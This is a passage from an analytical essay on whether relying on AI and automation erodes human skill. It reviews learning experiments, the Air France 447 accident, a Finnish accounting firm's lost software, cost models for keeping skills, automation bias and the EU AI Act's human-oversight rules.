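In practice, pupils without AI scored 28 out of 100, those with the plain chatbot 42, and those with the hints about 65. In the exam, pupils without AI scored 32, those who had used the plain chatbot 27, and those who had used the hints 32. The loss from the plain chatbot is 17% of the control group's score. (Shen and Tamkin's 17 is a number of percentage points, and as a share of their control group's score it comes to about 25%.)

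The hints avoided the loss, but pupils who had them did no better in the exam than pupils who had never had a chatbot, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. The estimate rules out a gain of more than about 7%. Pupils with the hints believed they had helped in the exam, while pupils with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. Learners' own reports are therefore no better a guide than those of experienced professionals.

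Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to pupils using the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Alternatively, the chatbot may have taught pupils mistakes, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers to the practice problems. The researchers therefore checked whether pupils did worse on exam questions that matched the problems it often got wrong. Their estimates imply that a chatbot that never made mistakes would still have lowered pupils' scores by 3.5 points out of 100, about two-thirds of the average loss. This favours the crutch explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero loss.

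Only the chatbot that gave hints had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from withholding answers and how much from being accurate.

### Puzzles and essays

The result of an experiment with logic puzzles is less clear than its summary makes it seem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 adults to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants did some puzzles alone, practised for 20 minutes, then did more alone. They were randomly assigned to three groups. During practice, two of the groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which was always right, show them where one object belonged. The fraction was smaller for one of these groups.

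All three groups were about equally accurate on the final puzzles. The group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had help and 87 for the group with expensive help. Cheap help may therefore have made people somewhat slower, but there is no sign that expensive help did any harm.

Wu and colleagues' more interesting finding is that people who spent more of the practice time working on puzzles alone before asking for help improved more. The number of times they asked made no difference after accounting for initial ability. This suggests that someone who struggles for two minutes and then asks would learn more than someone who asks at once. But participants chose when to ask, so this is only a correlation, and the range of plausible values barely excludes zero. The researchers also found that, for people who had used the AI, practice scores overstated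 how well they would later do alone.

The most famous experiment on AI and learning is much weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed less connected activity across the brain. Only 18 people came back for the last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. Liu and colleagues include the study among those "limited to small samples", and the session that matters most had too few people to support much of a conclusion. A more basic problem is that anyone who gets help with a task will probably think less hard while doing it, and a recording of brain activity doesn't show how well they would write next month without the help.

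### Where machines have helped people learn

The best-known result in AI's favour comes from a randomised trial in physics at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems together instead of listening to a lecture. According to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more from the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated.

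This was a demanding comparison for the tutor. The University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics* points out that the researchers compared it with the best current teaching, not with lectures, which teach introductory physics badly. Miller said in Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) that the course was already very well taught. The researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce students to difficult material, so that teachers can spend class time on more advanced problems.

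The result shows that AI needn't prevent learning. It is less clear that the AI caused the improvement, because students used the tutor alone at home, and some may simply have liked going at their own speed. Adaptive tutoring software also doesn't always teach more than simpler software. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* includes four comparisons of the two in high-school physics, and only one found that pupils learned more from the adaptive kind.

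Other experiments agree with the Harvard trial. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared hints from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors and with no help, using 274 people and four areas of mathematics. People with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, and people without help by about 2%. ChatGPT's hints did slightly better than the human tutors' hints, but the difference could be due to chance. However, it is easier to outperform people who have no help than people who have textbooks, as the Turkish pupils without AI had.

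Fan also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), which is harder to dismiss because it used supervised tests and retested participants after a week. Among its 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained at the retest. The gains were mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

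Calculators have been studied for longer. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 review found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching got better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic in every grade except the fourth. In that grade, when pupils are nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Ellington's 2003 review found improvements when pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests didn't allow calculators, the results were mixed, but using them in lessons did no harm.

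Some of the improvement in Ellington's review was therefore performance with the tool, as in the Turkish practice sessions. But using calculators did no harm in tests without them, which is a better result than the plain chatbot's. The pupils using calculators still had lessons in arithmetic, and because a calculator can't read a word problem, they had to work out for themselves which numbers to multiply.

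### Who does the reasoning

Most of these results fit the explanation that people learn the parts of a task they think through themselves. The plain chatbot gave pupils the method and the answer. Contractor and Reyes's participants kept their gains if they had used the AI to understand something. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training against a chess computer raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves.

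The explanation also fits the programmers who repeatedly asked the assistant to find their errors. They got the lowest scores, even though they wrote more of their own code than those who had the assistant write everything. They relied on the assistant to work out why their code failed, and the quiz included questions on finding errors.

The evidence that learners' own reasoning makes the difference is indirect. Fan separates the kind of help that researchers assign from the thinking that learners actually do. A pupil whose chatbot gives only hints can keep asking for them until the answer is obvious, and a pupil given a complete solution can cover it up and try the problem first. Fan counts three experiments that randomly assigned the kind of help and none that assigned the thinking, so she calls the explanation a strong candidate that nobody has yet established.

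The three experiments, including the Turkish one, do show that the kind of help matters. In another, by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They did all the responding themselves and improved by almost a full standard deviation, which is a very large effect.

The remaining experiment suggests that less help isn't always better. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students who were told what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only questions to reflect on. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. Revising isn't the same as learning, but students who give up because they get too little help won't learn much.

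How much the learner already knows may matter too. Yao reports a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which practising patent lawyers drafted with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better on that task than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. These effects can cancel out in an average, so researchers who report only averages may miss the beginners who are falling behind.

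### How these studies mislead

Nearly all of these experiments are short. Liu and colleagues' participants had the AI for about 10 to 15 minutes, the programmers had it for 35 minutes, and the Turkish pupils had it for parts of four lessons. Experiments this short can't show how AI affects skills that take much longer to develop, such as programming. A small loss could grow with every session, or it could disappear as people realize that they are learning nothing and change how they use the machine.

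Most of the tests also came immediately after practice. The benefits of desirable difficulties tend to appear only later, so these tests might underestimate the harm of easy practice. Barcaui (2025), reviewed by Fan, gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied in the traditional way. This is the best evidence so far that a loss can last, but it comes from one study in one setting.

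The programmers' quiz differed from real work because it included no code writing, and at work they could have looked up what they had forgotten. Yao describes a rare measurement of real work, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when customer-service workers' AI assistant broke down. The workers still handled chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, which suggests that they had learned something from its advice. This needn't contradict the programming result, because speed in a chat is easier to pick up from examples than the ability to find a fault in unfamiliar code.

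The studies used older models than the ones people use now. GPT-4 got half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, and today's best models would do better. A better model would mislead fewer pupils, but it would also give them more reliable answers to copy. Programmers have since moved from asking an assistant for code to giving whole tasks to agents. Anthropic expects such tools to harm learning more than the assistant in the experiment did. That seems likely, because an agent's user doesn't have to work out what to ask at each step, but none of these researchers tested it.

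People in the control group may also secretly use AI, which makes the two groups more alike and can hide a real difference. Online experiments without supervision are especially open to this. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions lowered this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and the problem went away.

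Pooling the studies doesn't solve these problems. Fan cites a meta-analysis that found large average gains from ChatGPT, but reviewers who separate assisted performance from later learning say the same research shows a short-term boost with uncertain lasting benefit. Another meta-analysis, of AI in mathematics teaching, found a moderate benefit and strong signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In a review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects being studied.

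Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries to fix errors.

After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these signs more strongly improved less. Each additional standard deviation of the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear link. Among those who had started programming in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a bigger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds filter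 out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who practise with it.

This may be right, but good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt. They have less room to improve, which could explain the slower growth even if they didn't use AI. Yao also found that the change in people's practice didn't coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

### Why usage data can't settle it

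AI companies have millions of conversations, far more data than any of these researchers have. Fan argues that the data can't settle the question because of what she calls the stock–formation gap. The stock is the people in a society who already have a skill, while others are still forming it. Usage data mostly show the stock at work, and experiments on learning mostly involve small numbers of people who are still forming the skill.

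Her notation makes the gap exact. Let Y be the immediate output, such as an essay or a working program. Let K₀ be what a person can do unaided before a period of using AI, and K₁ what the same person can do unaided afterwards, including after a delay and on new problems. What they have learned is:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

A company's records contain Y but not K₀ or K₁, so no one can calculate ΔK from them, however many conversations they include. If every essay in the records got better next year, people might have become better writers, or they might have started letting the machine write for them.

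It is hard to tell from records of conversations with AI whether learners gain an ability. Anthropic classified more than four million conversations and found that people worked together with the AI in about 57% and handed the task over in about 43%. Most of these users were skilled professionals who had learned their work before AI, so the 57% is weak evidence that learners gain skills. In about 47% of a separate set of 574,740 conversations with students, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. This doesn't show that those students failed to learn, because a student who asks for a finished proof may be copying it or comparing it with her own, and the conversation would look the same.

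Records are more informative when the same website also tests people. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million interactions from a learning platform with its own tests. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones, as we would expect if they were handing over the work and learning less. FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed. Since ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, researchers also can't compare these students with similar ones who never had it.

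Fan proposes to close the gap with a study that asks users of general chatbots for permission to link their conversations to later tests without AI. The study would vary at random whether the chatbot gives them answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of their own attempt. It should include people at work as well as students, because by her definition an experienced programmer using an unfamiliar library is a beginner again.

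## Pricing a lapsed ability when the machine fails or errs

A lapsed ability does harm only when the machine stops and someone has to take over, or when the machine gives a wrong answer that someone should have caught. Both are rare with a good machine, so anyone deciding whether to keep an ability has to weigh the effort of regular practice against a loss that may never happen.

### Why reliable machines leave people unprepared

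*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a process partly because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator has to do the remaining tasks, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments Mackworth published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

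Watching an automated plant doesn't give an operator the skill to take it over. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. When the readings look odd, such a person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own corrections are making it swing. They also lack a current picture of the plant's state. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

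An operator gets weekly practice from a machine that fails every week but almost none from one that fails every ten years. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also reports a concern that supervisors then were relying on skills they had gained from years of running plants by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

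Her paper is an argument, not an experiment, and the control studies she cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than track individuals as their skills decline. The later simulator tests of airline pilots suggest that she was right to worry, though more about diagnosing faults than about handling the controls.

Bainbridge thinks machines should handle some failures without a skilled person. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a nuclear reactor, people are too slow, so the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make it automatic and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. Human skill is most valuable where nobody can simply stop the process but there is still some time to act, as in an aircraft.

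### Air France flight 447

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes the accident of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The plane was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed.

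The procedure for this fault required the pilots only to keep control of the aircraft, recognise that the speed readings were unreliable, and if necessary hold a safe nose angle and engine thrust. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

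The autopilot disconnected with a warning, so the pilots didn't have to detect the failure themselves, but they had difficulty taking over. In the previous six months the copilot at the controls had flown for 368 hours but made only 16 landings and 18 take-offs. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft in normal flight is already close to a stall. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the stall warning was coming.

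The accident is therefore partly a case of never-skilling, because autopilots normally fly the plane at that height and the copilots had had little chance to learn to do it themselves. The BEA also criticised current training for limiting pilots' ability to maintain basic flying skills, and recommended regular exercises in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude.

Lack of practice was only one cause. The industry already knew that the probes could ice up, and Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. The pilots got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, kept disappearing and coming back, and may have made pulling up look correct. The stall warning was also confusing, because the computers ignored its sensor whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots.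 The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall and started again when the copilot lowered the nose.

The captain hadn't clearly said who was in charge while he rested, and the shock of the failure disrupted the copilots' teamwork. Crews on other flights had also failed to react to stall warnings as expected, and tended to think the warnings were false.

We cannot tell from one accident how likely better-trained pilots would have been to save the aircraft. Better probes or a clearer display might also have saved it. To work out what practice is worth, an airline should therefore ask how much of the risk would remain after cheaper improvements to the aircraft.

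### Accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described a Finnish accounting firm in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and, in more detail, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm had software that managed fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and calculated their depreciation, the share of an asset's cost that a company writes off each year. Calculating depreciation is difficult in Finland because company accounts and tax returns follow different rules, and someone has to keep track of the differences.

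The firm used the software for over a decade according to the earlier paper, but from 2008 to 2015 according to the later one. The software filled in reports on a form identical to the tax office's. The accountants were legally responsible for these reports but came to submit them without examining them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied the answer the software suggested.

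In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. They wanted all their accounting on one system and didn't realise how much the accountants relied on the old one. The employee responsible for keeping up with the rules left soon afterwards. The old software had also been allocating the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, and some accountants hadn't known this needed doing. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's maker to find the errors.

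Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a feedback loop:

1. The work was tedious, so the accountants handed it to the software.
2. The software was reliable, so they became complacent. They stopped following what it did, keeping up with the tax rules and checking its reports.
3. Their skills declined, which made the work harder to do by hand and gave them more reason to rely on the software.

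The managers made this worse by encouraging training but not requiring it, since they saw the work getting done faster and without complaints. Nobody had any warning, because the reports stayed good while the accountants' skills declined.

The evidence for this loop comes from interviews, mostly about past events. Only four of the employees interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody tested their skills before or after. One accountant hadn't done the work before the software arrived, so she had no skill to lose.

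The accountants recovered by studying the tax rules, working out the old software's methods from its spreadsheets, and attending courses that the managers now made compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Because of the lapse, the firm had paid consultants, taken on extra work and lost some of its clients' trust. But it had also saved years of tedious work, and nobody has calculated whether the savings outweighed the losses. The firm might even have been right to let the skill lapse, and its only mistake might have been withdrawing the software without retraining anyone first.

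The firm could buy the ability back because the software's maker still had experts and because correcting tax errors can wait a few months. The copilots of flight 447 had about four minutes to respond. When there is no time to relearn an ability or call for help, people need to have it before the machine fails.

### What practice is worth as insurance

Keeping an ability for such emergencies is a kind of insurance. The premium is the cost of practice, and the payout is the loss that a practised person would prevent. The most that practice can be worth in a year is:

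V = N × p × L

Here N is the number of operations a year, p is the chance that the machine fails in a given operation, and L is the extra loss when an unpractised person takes over instead of a practised one.

Suppose a company runs 20,000 operations a year and its machine fails once in 10,000, so it can expect two failures a year. If each failure costs $50,000 more when the person taking over is out of practice, then practice is worth up to $100,000 a year, or less if it only partly restores the skill.

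Suppose the company has 20 operators and each practises for an hour a week, 46 weeks a year. If an hour costs $100 in wages and equipment, the company spends $92,000 a year, so the practice just about pays for itself.

If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, the company can expect one failure every five years, and practice is worth only $10,000 a year. That pays for 100 hours, or five hours per operator. To justify the old programme, the extra loss per failure would have to be about ten times as large:

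| Machine | Failures a year | Extra loss per failure | Most that practice is worth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Ten times as reliable | 0.2 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Ten times as reliable, costlier failures | 0.2 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Ten times as reliable, much costlier failures | 0.2 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

The value falls to $10,000 when the better machine fails in the same ways as before, only less often. Payroll software is a plausible example. If it crashes once every five years instead of twice a year, a clerk who has forgotten how to work out wages by hand will probably cause about as much trouble per crash as before.

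The loss might instead grow, for several reasons. Engineers tend to fix the easy faults first, so the remaining ones may be harder to handle. Operators also get less practice from real failures. With two failures a year among 20 operators, each can expect to deal with one every ten years, or one every hundred years with the better machine. A company that trusts its machine may also cut spare staff and backup equipment, or start using the machine for more dangerous jobs.

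Harder failures don't always make practice more valuable, because L is only the damage that practice would prevent. L is zero if a failure would destroy the plant whoever is in charge, or if anyone could deal with the problem by pressing a stop button.

Bainbridge can be right that the most reliable systems need the most training, even if practice for them may be worth less. She was considering how much training an operator needs to stay competent, which increases when the job no longer provides practice. The formula gives the value of that competence, which may decrease at the same time. Some companies might then sensibly let the ability lapse, but an airline probably shouldn't, because a single failure can kill hundreds of people and a skilled pilot can sometimes prevent those deaths.

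The company also has to know how reliable its machine is, which is difficult when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a machine fails no more than once in 100,000 operations, the company would need about 300,000 operations without a failure. That would take 15 years, and by then it would probably have replaced the machine or updated its software several times. Cancelling the practice after one year without a failure would be unwise, because even the original machine would have such a year about 14% of the time.

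### When failures come together

Engineers often install spares in case a part fails, which works well only if the part and its spares don't all fail for the same reason. Flight 447 had three sources of airspeed information. If each failed independently on one flight in a thousand, all three would fail together on only one flight in a billion. But ice crystals can block several probes at once, so the real risk depends mainly on how often aircraft meet such ice.

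The same problem affects the insurance calculation. The company's two failures a year are an average, and they could come as 200 failures on a single day once a century, perhaps because of a faulty software update. If each failure still costs an extra $50,000, the total is $10 million a century, which is the same $100,000 a year. But a company that can survive losing $100,000 every year may not survive losing $10 million in a day, so it should be willing to pay more to avoid the single-day loss. Each failure may also cost more when 200 happen at once, because customers can't get the work done elsewhere.

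But practised people can rescue only a limited number of operations at once. If each of the 20 operators can handle two that day, they save 40 operations and prevent $2 million of losses. Averaged over a century, their practice is worth only $20,000 a year. The company might do better to spend its money on a way to halt all the operations safely until someone fixes the machine.

Failures that affect many companies at once are a bigger problem. A hospital that has let a skill lapse can borrow staff from the hospital across town, unless both use the same software and it fails at both on the same day. The Finnish accountants could call the software's maker, but couldn't have if they had lost the software because its maker went bankrupt. A company that counts only what its experts are worth to itself leaves out the help they could give other companies. If every company does this, together they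 may keep fewer experts than they need.

### Checking a machine that is still running

A machine can give a wrong answer without setting off an alarm, so someone has to check its work. Bainbridge pointed out that it is odd for a company to install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer uses more information and works faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

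People often accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when they could check it, a tendency called automation bias. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The overall harm depends on how often the AI is wrong.

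A better machine can make people more careless. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and performed worse. The Finnish accountants similarly had little reason to check reports that were almost always right.

How much skill the checker needs depends on the task. Checking is easier than doing when the result can be tested without repeating the work. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer. A mathematical proof written in Lean, which software can check, is a more advanced example.

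When no simple test exists for a machine's output, checking the work is about as hard as doing it. To find out whether a summary of a contract leaves out an important clause, someone has to read the contract. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks suspicious. An accountant who had never learned that depreciation differences needed allocating would not have noticed that a report left them out.

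Careful checking can also cancel out the benefit of the machine. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added work. Learners who rely on a machine may fall furthest behind in the skill they need to check it, as the programmers with an AI assistant did.

### When a weaker checker makes things worse

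A person who checks a machine can correct its mistakes but can also change its correct answers. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, the checker corrects a share c of those errors, and the checker spoils a share f of the correct answers. Checking improves accuracy only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time, and a person checking it corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. The checker gains 5 percentage points and loses 4.5, so accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. If the same person checks a machine that is wrong only 1% of the time, with the same skill, the gain is half a point and the loss is almost 5 points, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 94.6%.

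This inequality gives all mistakes equal weight, but often they aren't equally bad. A doctor who overrules an AI to order another scan may be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm if these scans occasionally find a cancer. Someone deciding whether to keep a checker should therefore weigh each kind of mistake by how much harm it does.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled experiments and found that people tended to worsen the result when the machine was better at the task than they were. More recent studies have tested ways to prevent this.

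One way to avoid harm is to ask people only about the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an AI that was more accurate than a typical human rater overall but less accurate than people when its own confidence was low. The researchers used the AI's ratings when its confidence was high and human ratings when it was low. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it relies on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong, because people would never see the mistakes it made with high confidence.

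Combining human and AI judgements has improved accuracy only slightly so far. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that simply combining them raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly between them could have added at most 8.9 points.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to overseeing AI. They found considerable room for people and AI to correct each other, but the methods they tested for combining judgements improved little, on average, on the better of the two alone. People with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

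This result is awkward for anyone who employs people as a safeguard. The checkers had become worse at protecting against the AI's mistakes, but a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would think the assistance had made them better. To measure a checker's value, the manager has to count separately how many of the machine's errors the checker corrects and how many of its correct answers the checker changes to wrong ones.

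### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human checkers to reduce the risks of what it calls high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
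- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

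These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 identifies the right problem, but people who are aware of automation bias can't necessarily resist it. Neither article requires employers to measure how many errors an overseer catches, or how well the overseer does the task with the machine switched off. Employers could measure how many errors overseers catch by mixing known errors into their work. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Employers could avoid this loss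 of trust by using past cases in a separate test and telling overseers beforehand that some of the answers are wrong. However, people who expect errors will probably catch more of them than usual.

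## Working out whether further skill still pays

Most people who train for work do it to earn more, and would still train if machines never failed. Whether training pays depends on how much the skill adds to their wages, how long the extra pay lasts and what the training costs, and machines can change all three.

### The older dispute about machines and skill

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory where ten people, each doing a few steps of the work, made about 48,000 pins a day. He thought an untrained person working alone couldn't make twenty a day. Later in the book, he warned that people who spend their lives on a few simple operations have no occasion to think and lose the habit of it. To prevent this, he wanted the public to help pay for schools.

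Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers deskill workers on purpose. They split a skilled job into planning, which managers keep, and simple steps, which lower-paid workers can do. Someone who knows only one step is easy to replace and has little say in how fast the work goes. On this view, employers choose machines partly to gain control.

Some employers have certainly done this, but skilled work as a whole didn't disappear. In the United States in the 1980s, graduates' pay rose relative to other workers' even as graduates became more common, which Katz and Murphy (1992) explained by a growing demand for skill. Technology also creates new skilled jobs. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find that new kinds of work generate new areas of expertise that earn a premium, which helps explain why workers' share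 of national income held up through earlier waves of automation.

Braverman can still be right about particular trades, because demand for skilled people can rise across an economy while it falls in one trade. A bookkeeper considering an advanced course needs to know about the demand for skilled bookkeepers.

### Comparative advantage and a wage of two cents

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, which a producer has in a good when they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does. Suppose a machine can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make one unit of either. The machine is far better at both, but each unit of B takes it 72 seconds, in which it could have made two units of A. The person gives up only one unit of A to make a unit of B, so she should make B. Each unit she makes leaves the machine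 time to make two more units of A.

So she can still do useful work even though the machine is better than her at everything. But if the machine rents for $1 an hour, it makes B for 2 cents a unit, and nobody will pay her more than that per unit. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she earns at most $40. A course that doubled her speed would add another $40 a year, so it would have to be very cheap to be worth taking.

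She is better off trading than working alone. In an hour alone she could make one unit of A, while the 2 cents she earns in an hour buys two. But if she needs $30 a day for food and a room, 2 cents an hour won't keep her alive. Gains from trade therefore don't guarantee a living wage.

Her wage would be higher if machines were scarce. If customers bid the rent up to $1,000 an hour, the machine's B would cost $20 and she could earn up to $20 an hour with the same skill. How much she can earn therefore depends on both her skill and the cost of the machine time she saves.

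### What a course is worth

People pay for training now and earn more later, so economists treat skills as an investment, or human capital. A simple rule gives the value today of the extra pay from a course:

V = B × g × (1 − gᵀ) ÷ (1 − g), where g = (1 − d) × (1 − h) ÷ (1 + r)

B is the extra pay per year when the skill is new, and T is the number of years the person will keep working. The skill loses a share d of its value each year, because people forget and methods change. The discount rate r reflects people's preference for having money now rather than later. Finally, h is the chance each year that the skill becomes worthless, for example because a machine takes over the whole task.

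Suppose a course costs $10,000, including lost wages, and adds $2,000 a year to your pay for 20 years, with d and r both at 5%. If there is no risk of obsolescence, g is 0.905 and the extra pay is worth about $16,400, which is more than the course costs. With a 30% yearly chance of obsolescence, g falls to 0.633 and the extra pay is worth about $3,500. At that risk, the course would have to add about $5,800 a year to cover its cost.

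| Yearly chance that the skill becomes worthless | Value with 20 working years left | Value with 5 working years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16,400 | $7,500 |
| 5% | $11,600 | $6,500 |
| 10% | $8,600 | $5,600 |
| 30% | $3,500 | $3,100 |

Younger people usually have more reason to train because they have longer to benefit. This advantage almost disappears when the skill is likely to become obsolete soon. If the chance of obsolescence is 30% a year, a 45-year-old gains barely more from the course than a 60-year-old.

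Nobody knows the value of h for a particular skill, but someone deciding whether to take a course only needs to know if it is above or below the break-even point, which here is about 7.5% a year. A skill with that risk has a 46% chance of lasting ten years. So the learner can ask whether the skill has roughly an even chance of still being worth something in ten years. If she thinks the chance is much lower, she should look for something cheaper or quicker to learn.

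The rule is crude in some ways. It assumes that the risk is the same every year, though it may jump after a new model comes out, and that obsolescence is total, though part of a skill often survives. Someone who learned statistics by using one program still knows statistics when the program falls out of use. AI may also make the course cheaper, or raise the extra pay if people use the skill alongside it. Several studies that Yao cites found that information technology skills were losing value as technology changed well before generative AI, but the risk may now apply to many more kinds of work.

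### When automation raises experts' pay

B can rise or fall when a machine takes over part of a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) explain that the direction depends on which tasks the machine takes. They assume that a worker must be able to do every task in the job that the machine can't. If the machine takes the easy tasks, the job becomes harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. If it takes the hard tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls.

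Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed training, while inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
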